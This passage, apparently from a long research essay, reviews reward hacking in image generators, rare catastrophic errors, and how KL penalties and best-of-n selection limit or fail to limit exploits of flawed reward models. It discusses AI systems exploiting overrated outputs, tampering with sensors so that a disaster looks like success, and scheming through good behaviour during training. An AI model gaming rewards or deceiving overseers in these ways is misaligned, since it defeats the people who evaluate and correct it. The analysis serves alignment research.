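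In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates images from written descriptions. One experiment rewarded rendering requested words correctly, such as the name on a shop sign, and another rewarded getting the number, position and attributes of objects right. They also measured qualities that the reward did not cover, including how varied the images were and how much people would probably like them, as predicted by a separate model, HPSv3. Some runs included a KL penalty, which penalized moving away from the original generator.

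| Tuning | Text score | Object score | Predicted preference | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text reward, no penalty | 0.92 | 0.57 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text reward, with penalty | 0.86 | 0.64 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Object reward, no penalty | 0.61 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Object reward, with penalty | 0.64 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

Without a penalty, tuning greatly improved the target score but made the images less appealing and less varied. Many had blurred backgrounds and visual noise. With a penalty, the target score improved less, but predicted preference rose slightly above its starting level and most of the variety remained. These four runs omit a step that rescales the rewards. With that step and no penalty, preference and diversity fell slightly further. HPSv3 is itself a proxy, so the table does not directly measure how much people liked the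 images.

He and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to the roughly 10 percent of images whose scores looked most suspicious compared with two other reward models' ratings. In the object experiment, this gave a score of 0.95 and a predicted preference of 9.27, compared with a predicted preference of 6.91 for the unpenalized run in the table. If so few images need a penalty, the exploitable errors may be concentrated in a small part of the generator's output, where disagreement between reward models can reveal them. Comparing reward models would not reveal errors that they all share.

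Optimization also brought improvements. The researchers asked for pictures of ten objects after training on pictures of one to nine. The original generator succeeded about 1 percent of the time. Tuning raised this to 9 percent with a strong penalty for unusual pictures, 28 percent with no penalty, and 38 percent with the selective method. So the strong penalty also held back a useful new skill.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked for errors shared by different rewards. They tuned a generator called Janus-Pro with a reward for predicted human preference (HPS, an earlier version of HPSv3), with two rewards for matching the description, and with a combination. The preference reward led to bright, over-saturated colors, and the matching rewards led to plain scenes centered on a single object. But all of them led to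 distorted shapes, including misshapen tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To see why, they assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one that people had judged to contain such flaws and one without. HPS scored the flawless image higher in only 108 pairs, barely better than chance. A popular model for rating the beauty of images did so in 84, worse than chance. If a scoring model can't tell a normal arm from an extra one, optimizing a generator for its scores won't discourage extra arms, however much those scores correlate with human preferences on ordinary pictures.

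Tuning with HPS had a mixed effect on image quality. Hong and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-4o, rate the images' realism from 0 to 1. Realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro but rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for the 1-billion-parameter version. The smaller model began with much worse images, so it may have had more to gain from a crude measure of quality before the measure's flaws mattered. This would fit simple models of Goodhart's law, in which selection on a flawed proxy helps at first and harms later, but two image models are too few to establish it.

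Hong and colleagues got more realistic images with a better detector. They used a general-purpose vision model to check for unrealistic flaws and added its rating to the reward. For the larger generator, this raised realism to 0.66, above its starting level, and the images still scored slightly higher for beauty than before any tuning.

Other groups report similar failures. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, color bias and unnatural lighting among the results of optimizing popular preference scores. It also describes proposed remedies, such as larger reward models and rewards based on comparing pairs of images. *PAST* (2026) presents a method for reducing reward hacking in diffusion models but calls the general problem unresolved.

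These failures are much milder than the static that a network classified as a lion. An over-saturated street or a person with an extra limb is still recognizable. One likely reason is that tuning starts from a generator that already produces realistic images and changes it gradually, so it never searches most of the space of possible images. Another is that developers stop tuning. When Hong and colleagues tuned with HPS, the measured scores began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps.

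### Which use resembles an acting AI

Grace and Soares can both be right about images. Networks that learn from examples seldom leave noses out of faces, which is good evidence against the worry that a network learning a complex concept will miss a crucial part of it. But a network that is reliable on typical images may still give its highest scores to terrible ones. How people use the network determines whether they see those errors.

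Suppose a generator produces one grotesque face in every 10,000, and a detector scores grotesque faces above all others. Someone who takes the first face has a 0.01 percent chance of getting a grotesque one. Someone who generates ten faces and keeps the highest-scoring one has a chance of about 0.1 percent, and with 100,000 faces the chance is over 99.99 percent. The generator and the detector are the same in all three cases.

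The argument from fragility holds only if advanced AI is like the person who draws 100,000 faces. Soares's defenders in the discussion thought it would be, because people will want AIs to do things better than people have done them before. For example, copying typical human essays does not produce an unusually good one, so something must judge which essays are better, and the AI must find those that score well. On this view, a face generator is a poor model of an AI that acts, because the generator only has to match what already exists.

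Their opponents replied that people make good pictures by giving a generator a description and having it draw a realistic image that fits, not by maximizing a detector's score. A planning system might similarly draw from a learned range of realistic plans and favor those likely to turn out well. Turner goes further and denies that an agent would try to maximize its own concepts at all.

One of Soares's defenders accepted that keeping plans realistic would help, but thought it would sacrifice too much, because many good futures would look strange by present standards and an AI held close to familiar plans could not reach them. The results on counting objects give this some support, since the strong penalty limited improvement in a skill the original generator lacked. But the selective penalty did better than no penalty on the same test, so the loss may depend on how developers restrain the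 system. The two kinds of planner also differ only by degree. One participant reported that when a diffusion model generates plans, giving more influence to the network that scores them produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

In each image experiment, a person decided whether to draw a sample, search for a maximum or tune the generator, and how far to go. An advanced AI that makes its own plans would do whichever of these its training had led it to do, and experiments on images cannot show which that would be.

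## From pictures to actions: rare errors and outcomes people cannot judge

Suppose an advanced AI chooses plans the way a face generator produces faces, by drawing a typical one from the range it has learned rather than searching for the one that scores highest. Grace's portraits would then be evidence about the right kind of system, and Soares's question about the most face-like image would matter much less. But a single bad plan can do far more harm than a bad picture. People are also worse at judging plans than faces, and an AI that carries out a plan changes the situation it has to deal with next.

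### Rare errors

Ege Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed Grace's essay soon after it appeared, in a conversation later published online. Erdil was less worried about AI than Grace, but he found her reasons unconvincing. He argued that good average behavior does not limit the damage in the worst case. He guessed that one or two of every million faces from the website Grace used would look very unrealistic. A bad face harms nobody, and developers can correct the fault. An AI that made high-stakes decisions with the same error rate might do irreparable damage the first time it went wrong.

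If each decision independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, the chance of making *n* decisions without such a failure is (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. That is 99 percent for 10,000 decisions, about 37 percent for a million and about 0.005 percent for ten million. A 99 percent chance of making a million decisions without a serious failure requires a failure rate of about one in 100 million.

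Ordinary test sets are far too small to establish a rate like that. An AI that fails 0.3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers usually evaluate language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times in a day of a billion queries.

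Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from a small test. They estimate how often each query would produce the unwanted behavior if it were repeated many times, since a model that nearly always refuses a request may occasionally comply. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to a larger number of queries. In experiments on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Developers could therefore foresee some failures too rare to appear in a test, but only if the test queries resemble the ones the model will later receive.

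Fernandez found a one-in-a-million error rate reassuring because he had started from the view that a superintelligence would probably aim at a worthless world. An AI whose actions are nearly all good is much safer than one whose every action serves a bad end. Erdil was not reassured, because he expected many AIs to make so many decisions that something would eventually go wrong. But he thought most failures would be far less bad than a worthless world.

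Fernandez's distinction supports a reply to the objection. Unlike a maximizer, a sampler does not seek out its errors. Like the person who takes the first face, it will rarely pick a disastrous plan, even if such plans get the highest scores. A system that errs at random is also unlikely to take control of a country, because that would probably require a long series of actions toward the same end.

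This reply assumes that nobody else searches for errors. A user who wants instructions for making a poison can ask in a thousand ways and keep the answer that works. The reply also assumes that people can recover from any single error, which may be false for an AI that controls a chemical plant.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described when people can recover from an AI's mistakes. He calls a setting low-stakes if no small number of the AI's decisions matters much to people, and they care only about its average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This rules out settings in which an AI could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do serious harm before anyone can respond.

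In a low-stakes setting, developers can keep retraining the AI on the decisions it faces, which is known as online learning. The AI may perform badly for a while when it encounters something new, but the next round of training corrects it. The developers don't need to anticipate every difficult situation, because the mistakes the AI makes before it is retrained do little harm.

Christiano also states the goal mathematically. Let ρ be the largest loss that one decision can cause, *k* the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can train it on the results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The AI's total loss, beyond what a well-aligned AI would lose, should grow no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. Suppose that the worst decision costs $1 and retraining lags 100 decisions behind. Ignoring a constant factor, an AI that meets the goal could lose at most $100,000 more than a well-aligned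 AI over a million decisions, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, it could lose at most $1 million more, or 1 cent per decision. But if one decision could destroy a city, ρ would be so large that an AI could destroy the city and still meet the goal.

The standard proof of a limit like this covers only convex problems, in which a learner cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, though Christiano expects something similar to hold in practice.

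The stakes are clearly low for a face generator, and for many AI systems that write drafts or recommend films. Developers can also lower the stakes for a more capable system by limiting what it can do and reviewing its actions before they take effect. But online learning works only if the training signal distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. Christiano warns that if people can't understand what AI systems are doing, a society with many safeguards could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which looks alarming.

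### Outcomes people cannot judge

People recognize faces almost perfectly, so they can reliably tell a face generator when it has made a mistake, but they are much worse at recognizing good outcomes. Fernandez thought this was the most important difference between faces and values. An AI's training examples may therefore include terrible plans that look excellent to people, and the AI will learn to treat those plans as good. In the conversation, he gave the example of making sure that a diamond is still in a room. A camera may show the diamond in its place because it is there, or because a thief has put a photograph of it in front of the lens.

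Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree with Grace that an AI would do little harm if its values were only slightly wrong in every possible situation. But they expect training on human judgments to produce a different kind of error, in which the AI's values fail to distinguish how things are from how people think they are. Such values might be nearly right in ordinary situations, yet give a very high rating to outcomes where an AI tampered with sensors to make a disaster look like a success. Jenner and Treutlein add that it would be unsafe to optimize even a perfect prediction of which outcomes people would say they prefer.

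Errors of this kind may be part of an AI's typical output, even if the AI doesn't search for them. Suppose a company collects 1,000 plans for cutting its costs, 600 good and 400 harmful. Its reviewers approve all the good plans and reject 90 percent of the harmful ones. Of the 640 approved plans, 40 are harmful, so a model that imitated the approved plans perfectly would produce a harmful plan about 6 percent of the time. Collecting more plans approved by the same reviewers would not lower that figure. If the harmful plans that passed review also looked slightly better to the reviewers than the good ones, tuning the model for their approval would raise it.

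Fernandez considered training a model to give a situation a high score only if people are confident that it is good, and a low score if they are unsure or disagree. Erdil replied that an AI could propose situations that people would confidently but wrongly judge to be good. Fernandez concluded that Grace's argument had shifted the main difficulty from the complexity of human values to finding out what an AI knows about the results of its plans, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. Erdil thought that fragility still mattered, because a hidden error does the most damage when a powerful optimizer takes it to an extreme.

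The objection is weaker for tasks whose results people can check. An engineer can load a bridge and see whether it holds. An AI could also imitate only plans that people have tried and found to work, although some harms take decades to appear. But Jenner and Treutlein point out that no one has examples of superhuman performance for an AI to imitate.

### Actions that change the situation

A face generator's output has no effect on the next request it receives, but an AI that manages a warehouse and orders too much stock will have to run an overfull warehouse the following week. If its training covered only well-run warehouses, it may be more likely to make a second mistake than it was to make the first.

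The effect can be large even when the first error is rare. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the AI has a 0.1 percent chance of an error at each step. If errors don't affect later steps, it will make one error on average. But if the first error leads to situations so unfamiliar that it gets every remaining step wrong, it will make about 370 errors on average. A test that presents each step separately, always starting from a familiar situation, would measure the same 0.1 percent error rate in both cases. Real systems fall between these extremes, since they can often notice a mistake and recover.

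Erdil gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level. According to him, it can't handle positions that would never arise in real play, because its training never rewarded it for handling them. He expects AI systems in the wider world to have the same weakness, where the stakes are much higher.

More ambitious tasks may also lead an AI to use less familiar methods. Jenner and Treutlein argue that a system that reliably achieves something humanity currently cannot must, almost by definition, find new ways of doing it. They think most of these new ways would involve dangerous steps, such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Their prediction is about which plans work, so it could be true even of an AI that considers only a few plans and accepts the first good one.

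Recent evidence suggests that testing can miss problems of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work for long periods revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, improved the model and its safeguards, then restored limited access. Online correction worked here as Christiano described, but it worked because the failures were small enough to survive.

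### The comparison with image classifiers

Carlsmith argues that a system can have somewhat strange concepts and still handle unfamiliar situations well. His main comparison is with image classifiers, whose weakness to adversarial examples suggests that they do not recognize cats the way people do. They can still label new photographs, even ones unlike their training data, reliably enough to be useful. Carlsmith thinks an AI faces a similar task when choosing an action that follows its instructions. It needs to sort the options correctly in the situations it meets, not in every situation anyone could construct.

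He also suspects that classifying photographs of cats requires a less accurate concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible, because classification does not push the concept to an extreme. This fits the idea that a sampler is safer than a maximizer. Few ordinary photographs are adversarial examples, so finding one usually requires a search. If an AI searched just as hard for actions that scored well because of errors in its concepts, the success of classifiers on ordinary photographs would be weak evidence that the AI was safe.

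Carlsmith's comparison assumes that the training data is accurate, so it does not answer Fernandez's objection. If people label a disastrous plan as good, an AI that generalizes perfectly from their labels will also treat similar plans as good. The comparison also assumes that the AI is not scheming, meaning behaving well during training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later. A cat classifier has no reason to scheme, but Carlsmith considers scheming by advanced AI a serious danger and discusses it separately.

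Even with both assumptions, classifiers show that useful reliability is possible, but not that it is high enough to prevent disasters. A classifier that mislabels one unfamiliar cat in 1,000 may be good enough for sorting holiday photos. But an AI that had 1,000 opportunities a day to do something irreversible, and wrongly took one in 1,000, would cause about one disaster a day. Carlsmith accepts that standards must be "radically higher" for AIs that might destroy the world. He also says he is not an expert on how well classifiers generalize, and calls for experiments that train an AI on one set of options and test it on another.

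The size of the shift matters too. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training, simply because it is more intelligent and has more options. Carlsmith replies that developers might be able to avoid such a large shift. They could increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to seize power, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. The AI would still face a change when it first had a real opportunity to do harm, but its abilities would not suddenly increase at the same time.

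Carlsmith does not expect this to prevent every failure. If a few copies of an AI misbehave on strange inputs, he thinks people could use the many other copies to help deal with the failing ones. That requires that the damage can be contained and that most copies keep working. Copies of the same model have the same flaws, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. The plan is therefore much more likely to work if only a few copies receive such inputs at once.

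## What a KL penalty does to a trained model

A model that only draws typical samples from what it has learned rarely picks a disastrous plan. But after training a base model to predict text that people wrote, most developers use reinforcement learning to raise its scores from a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an output. This optimizes the model for a flawed proxy. To limit the damage, developers often add a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Kwa and colleagues describe the penalty's main purpose as keeping outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its errors should be small.

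The penalty makes the model resemble the regularized tutor, who needs a good reason to depart from normal teaching. How well the penalty protects people depends on its strength and on how rare and how overrated the harmful outputs are.

### KL divergence

Suppose a base model responds to a stuck pupil with a hint 90 percent of the time and with the full answer 10 percent of the time. After training, it does each half the time. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the base model is the average of ln(trained probability / base probability), weighted by how often the trained model gives each response:

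0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

The divergence is measured in nats, the unit that results from using natural logarithms. It is zero if the two models behave identically and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric. Moving from 90/10 to 50/50 gives a divergence of 0.51 nats, while moving from 50/50 to 90/10 gives 0.37.

KL divergence increases much more when a rare response becomes common than when a common one becomes slightly more common. Raising a response's probability from 10 to 20 percent adds 0.04 nats, while raising it from one in a billion to 10 percent adds 1.7 nats. If the base model never gives a response, any chance of the trained model giving it makes the divergence infinite. So if the base model is very unlikely to do something terrible, a small KL divergence is supposed to keep it very unlikely. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen,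 Bengio and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges this advantage, though it criticizes the way developers use KL penalties.

### The penalized objective and its optimum

Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability of giving output x, π(x) the trained model's probability, and r(x) the reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single output with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even if the reward were perfect.

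With the penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(r(x)/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which goes as follows:

1. The objective is the sum, over all outputs, of π(x) × [r(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x))].
2. Define π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.
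3. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β ln(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β ln Z.
4. Substituting this into the first line turns the objective into β ln Z − β × KL(π‖π\*).

Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when KL(π‖π\*) is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*.

The formula implies that only differences in reward matter. If one output's reward exceeds another's by β, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by *e*, or about 2.7. If it exceeds the other's by 6.9β, training multiplies those odds by about 1,000. A large enough difference in reward can therefore always make up for a lower base probability, and the difference needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two base probabilities.

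### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues noticed that this formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which describes how to revise probabilities in response to evidence. The base model supplies the prior probabilities, and exp(r(x)/β) serves as the evidence.

Suppose a base model gives two replies equally often, and a reader would accept the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3. Let the reward be the logarithm of the probability of acceptance, and let β be 1. The formula multiplies 0.5 by 0.9 and 0.5 by 0.3, then rescales the products to sum to 1, so the trained model gives the first reply 75 percent of the time. Someone could get the same result without training by drawing replies from the base model, showing each to the reader, and keeping those the reader accepts.

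A lower β gives the same evidence more weight. Setting β = 0.5 has the same effect as requiring two independent readers to accept each reply, and it raises the first reply's share to 90 percent. Setting β = 0.1 is like requiring ten readers, and the second reply almost disappears. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update to the pre-trained model.

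This reading supports the view that trained models stay near typical behavior. It implies that a predictor of human text trained with a penalty still samples from the range of things people might write, with the proportions shifted toward what people like, and does not become a maximizer. Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the method works because it keeps the model close to a target distribution, not because it maximizes reward. They point out that reinforcement learning without the penalty makes text less fluent and varied, while some methods that aim directly at a target distribution, without maximizing any reward, work well.

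Measurements of training give this some support. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that in well-tuned runs with a KL penalty, divergence from the base model grew at first and then rose only slowly, so the models stayed close to where they started. Training was much less stable with an alternative method that encouraged varied outputs without comparing them to the base model's.

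But the Bayesian reading does not guarantee a modest update. Strong enough evidence can overturn any prior that isn't zero, and here the evidence comes from a reward model that may be wrong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### When a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a base model gives an ordinary answer with probability 0.9, a better answer with probability 0.0999, and an exploit with probability 0.0001. The exploit is a worthless answer that the reward model badly overrates. The rewards are 1, 2 and 10. The true values are 1, 2 and 0. The formula gives these results for different strengths of penalty:

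| | Base model | β = 4 | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 90% | 87.4% | 83.8% | 45.4% | 0.01% |
| Better answer | 9.99% | 12.5% | 15.3% | 13.7% | 0.01% |
| Exploit | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.84% | 40.9% | 99.98% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| Average reward | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 4.82 | 10.00 |
| Average true value | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

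At β = 2, the penalty works as intended. The better answer becomes more common, and the exploit gets less than 1 percent of the probability. Halving β to 1 raises the exploit's share to 41 percent. The change is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on 1/β. The exploit's reward is 9 higher than the ordinary answer's, so training multiplies the exploit's odds against the ordinary answer by 90 at β = 2 and by about 8,100 at β = 1. Before training, the ordinary answer was 9,000 times as likely as the exploit, so at β = 1 the two become almost equally likely.

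A rarer exploit would take over only under a weaker penalty. If its base probability were one in a million, its probability in the trained model would be only 0.7 percent at β = 1. But adding 4.6 to its reward would offset a hundredfold lower base probability, because *e* to the power 4.6 is about 100.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) presents a similar small model, in which the reward favors two bad outputs that are rare at first. As the penalty weakens, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. In another of the paper's examples, the reward's largest error is on an output that is already common, and even a restricted form of optimization cuts the true reward to about 0.04. A KL penalty offers little protection against such an error, because making a common output more common barely increases the KL divergence. For example, raising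 an output's probability from 90 percent to 100 percent adds only 0.11 nats.

Experiments with language models also show that optimizing a proxy reward can eventually lower the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a language model was optimized for a smaller model's scores, its KL divergence grew and those scores kept rising, but its score from the large model rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) ran a larger version and found that the useful amount of KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Doubling the useful divergence would therefore require roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

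The formula describes the model that training would produce if it ran to completion, but real training usually stops sooner. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on true reward as stopping early. The penalty raised the proxy reward achievable at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the true reward. They warned that this result could depend on their training setup. If it holds more generally, a developer who trains without a penalty but stops early may get similar protection, and one cannot tell from β alone how far a model has moved.

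### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also optimize for a reward without training the model, by generating *n* outputs and keeping the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence of this procedure from the base model is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

To derive the formula, let *u* be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower than a given output. For an ordinary sample, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, the probability density at *u* is *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹, because any of the *n* outputs could be the best and the other *n* − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of ln(*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-*n* outputs. Since ln *u* averages −1/*n* for these outputs, the divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is about 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

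Researchers had often treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound, though a close one when each possible output is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large *n* becomes, selection can at most make the better output certain, so the KL divergence from the original model never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

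In the example with the exploit, taking the best of 1,000 samples produces the exploit 9.5 percent of the time and the better answer nearly all the rest of the time. The average true value is 1.81, and the KL divergence is 2.6 nats. Training at β = 1 moves the model only slightly further, to 3.1 nats, but produces the exploit 41 percent of the time and lowers the average true value to 0.73. Best-of-*n* does better here because it uses only the order of the scores. It is no more likely to choose an exploit with a reward of 10 than one with a reward of 2.1, whereas the penalized objective favors the exploit more as its reward increases. With 100,000 samples, however, best-of-*n* would also choose the exploit almost every time.

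The two methods can therefore have similar KL divergences and very different results. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reached a far higher KL divergence than best-of-*n* for a similar amount of optimization, and they advised against using KL divergence to compare optimization pressure across methods.

### What a KL limit allows

Best-of-*n* can make any output at most *n* times as likely as it is under the base model, because each of the *n* samples has only the base model's chance of being that output. If the base model does something once in a billion attempts, the best of 1,000 samples will do it at most about once in a million. But a different policy with the same KL divergence from the base model, 5.9 nats, could do it 32 percent of the time.

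To find the most that a KL limit allows, let *p* be an event's base probability and *q* its probability after training. The cheapest way to raise *p* to *q* is to scale up every output that involves the event by the same factor, and scale down all the others by another. Only two outcomes then matter, and the largest *q* within a limit of *K* nats solves

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) = *K*.

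*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same equation to find the worst case within a KL limit. Making the event certain costs ln(1/*p*), which is 20.7 nats for a one-in-a-billion event. The table shows the highest probability an event can reach within smaller limits:

| KL limit (nats) | Base probability 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
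|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 41% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% | 52% |

A KL limit of 10 nats still allows a one-in-a-billion event to become more likely than not, because KL divergence averages the logarithms of the changes in probability. Going from one in a billion to 52 percent multiplies the event's probability by about 500 million, but the logarithm of that factor is only 20, and it gets only about half the weight in the average. To keep the event below one in a million with a KL limit alone, a developer would have to set the limit at about 0.000006 nats. A quantilizer is stricter because it limits the factor itself.

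The same limit restricts averages much more tightly. The proof by Aouad and colleagues implies that if the base model's rewards are normally distributed, *K* nats can raise the average reward by at most √(2*K*) standard deviations, or about 4.5 for 10 nats. A developer who watched only the average might see a moderate improvement and miss a large change in one rare behavior.

A limit permits such a change, but training will make it only if the reward is high enough. With a fixed β and a bounded reward, the formula limits how much training can raise the probability of any single output. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and β is 1, training can multiply an output's probability by at most *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a one-in-a-billion output would stay below 0.003 percent. This protection weakens if β falls, and Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to hold the KL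 divergence near a target. It disappears if the reward has no upper limit, which is why heavy-tailed reward errors are dangerous even with a penalty.

How rare an exploit is depends on whether it is one particular string of text or a general kind of behavior. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences (strings of words and word fragments) that a reward model would overrate. The base model's probability of producing the best one was about *e*⁻¹³⁴⁰. Producing it 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence for very little extra reward, so a KL penalty is very effective against that kind of exploit. But many different replies can flatter the user, and people flatter often enough that a model trained on their writing will too. Making flattery much more common might add less than a nat. A base model that imitates people may also assign too high a probability to harmful actions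 in unfamiliar situations, which would reduce the KL penalty on those actions further.

A small KL divergence per token can also allow a large change in behavior over a long task. Cohen and colleagues explain that the KL divergence over a whole run is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. Training could concentrate nearly all of that in one decision, such as whether to delete a database, and leave the rest of the text almost unchanged.

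Changes in rare behavior can also be hard to see in ordinary use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trained language models to keep a password secret. Their method reduced the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk, but it changed the start of the models' responses to ordinary prompts less than a hundredth as much, as measured by KL divergence. The hidden change made these models safer, but a change for the worse could equally leave a small KL divergence on ordinary prompts.

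## Where KL penalties stop protecting

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues found that a KL penalty can fail to protect people when the reward model makes extreme errors, and Cohen and colleagues found that it can also fail when the base model is unsure what people would do. Since then, many published methods for training models to reason have dropped the penalty.

### Unlimited reward at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues again treat the reward as true value plus an error, but they study training with a KL penalty. If true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, lowering the penalty's weight, β, makes the average true value grow without limit, as harder selection does.

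If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base model stays arbitrarily close to zero. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy is essentially no better than the base model, because a tiny KL divergence can't shift the average of a light-tailed quantity very far.

Such a policy raises the probability of exceeding a very high reward level *t* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. Each output above *t* has a reward of at least *t*, so together these outputs add about *c* or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly *c*/*t* times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. For a heavy-tailed reward, that logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as *t* increases.

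Suppose the base model's reward exceeds any level *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*³. The reward then has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The table shows three ways of raising the average by 10. The last column gives the most that the same KL divergence could add to the average if rewards were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Reward level | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Largest rise with normal rewards |
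|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 6.7% | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.67% | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.0007% | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the model produces an extreme output about once in 150,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as it did before. Users would notice no improvement, even though the average reward rises from 1.5 to 11.5.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow during training, in which case true value might grow too. They are more worried about developers who adjust β to hold the KL divergence near a target. A model at that target can still raise its reward through more extreme exploits if it offsets the added divergence by exploiting less often or giving up some quality elsewhere. Once the reward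 is large, the model loses less by giving up quality, so they expect true value to end up near its starting level.

### The tails of real reward models

A reward model takes text of limited length as input, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But they could still look heavy-tailed over the range that training reaches. Kwa and colleagues looked for this in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion.

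They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts were roughly normally distributed, and so were the smaller model's scores for the random strings. The distribution of Starling's scores for the random strings was ambiguous, but a chat model is a more realistic starting point for training than a generator of random tokens. They also searched for overrated text, and the best token sequence they found scored only 2.24 with Starling, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's output.

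This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove it, because the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed, independent errors also wouldn't explain why true reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

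They also caution that future sources of reward may be heavy-tailed. For example, a developer might reward a stock-trading agent with its profits, and financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Why a predictor gives weight to things people would never do

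The usual argument for the KL penalty assumes that the base model almost never does things people would never do. Cohen and colleagues object that the base model only predicts what people would do, and a good predictor's predictions remain somewhat uncertain.

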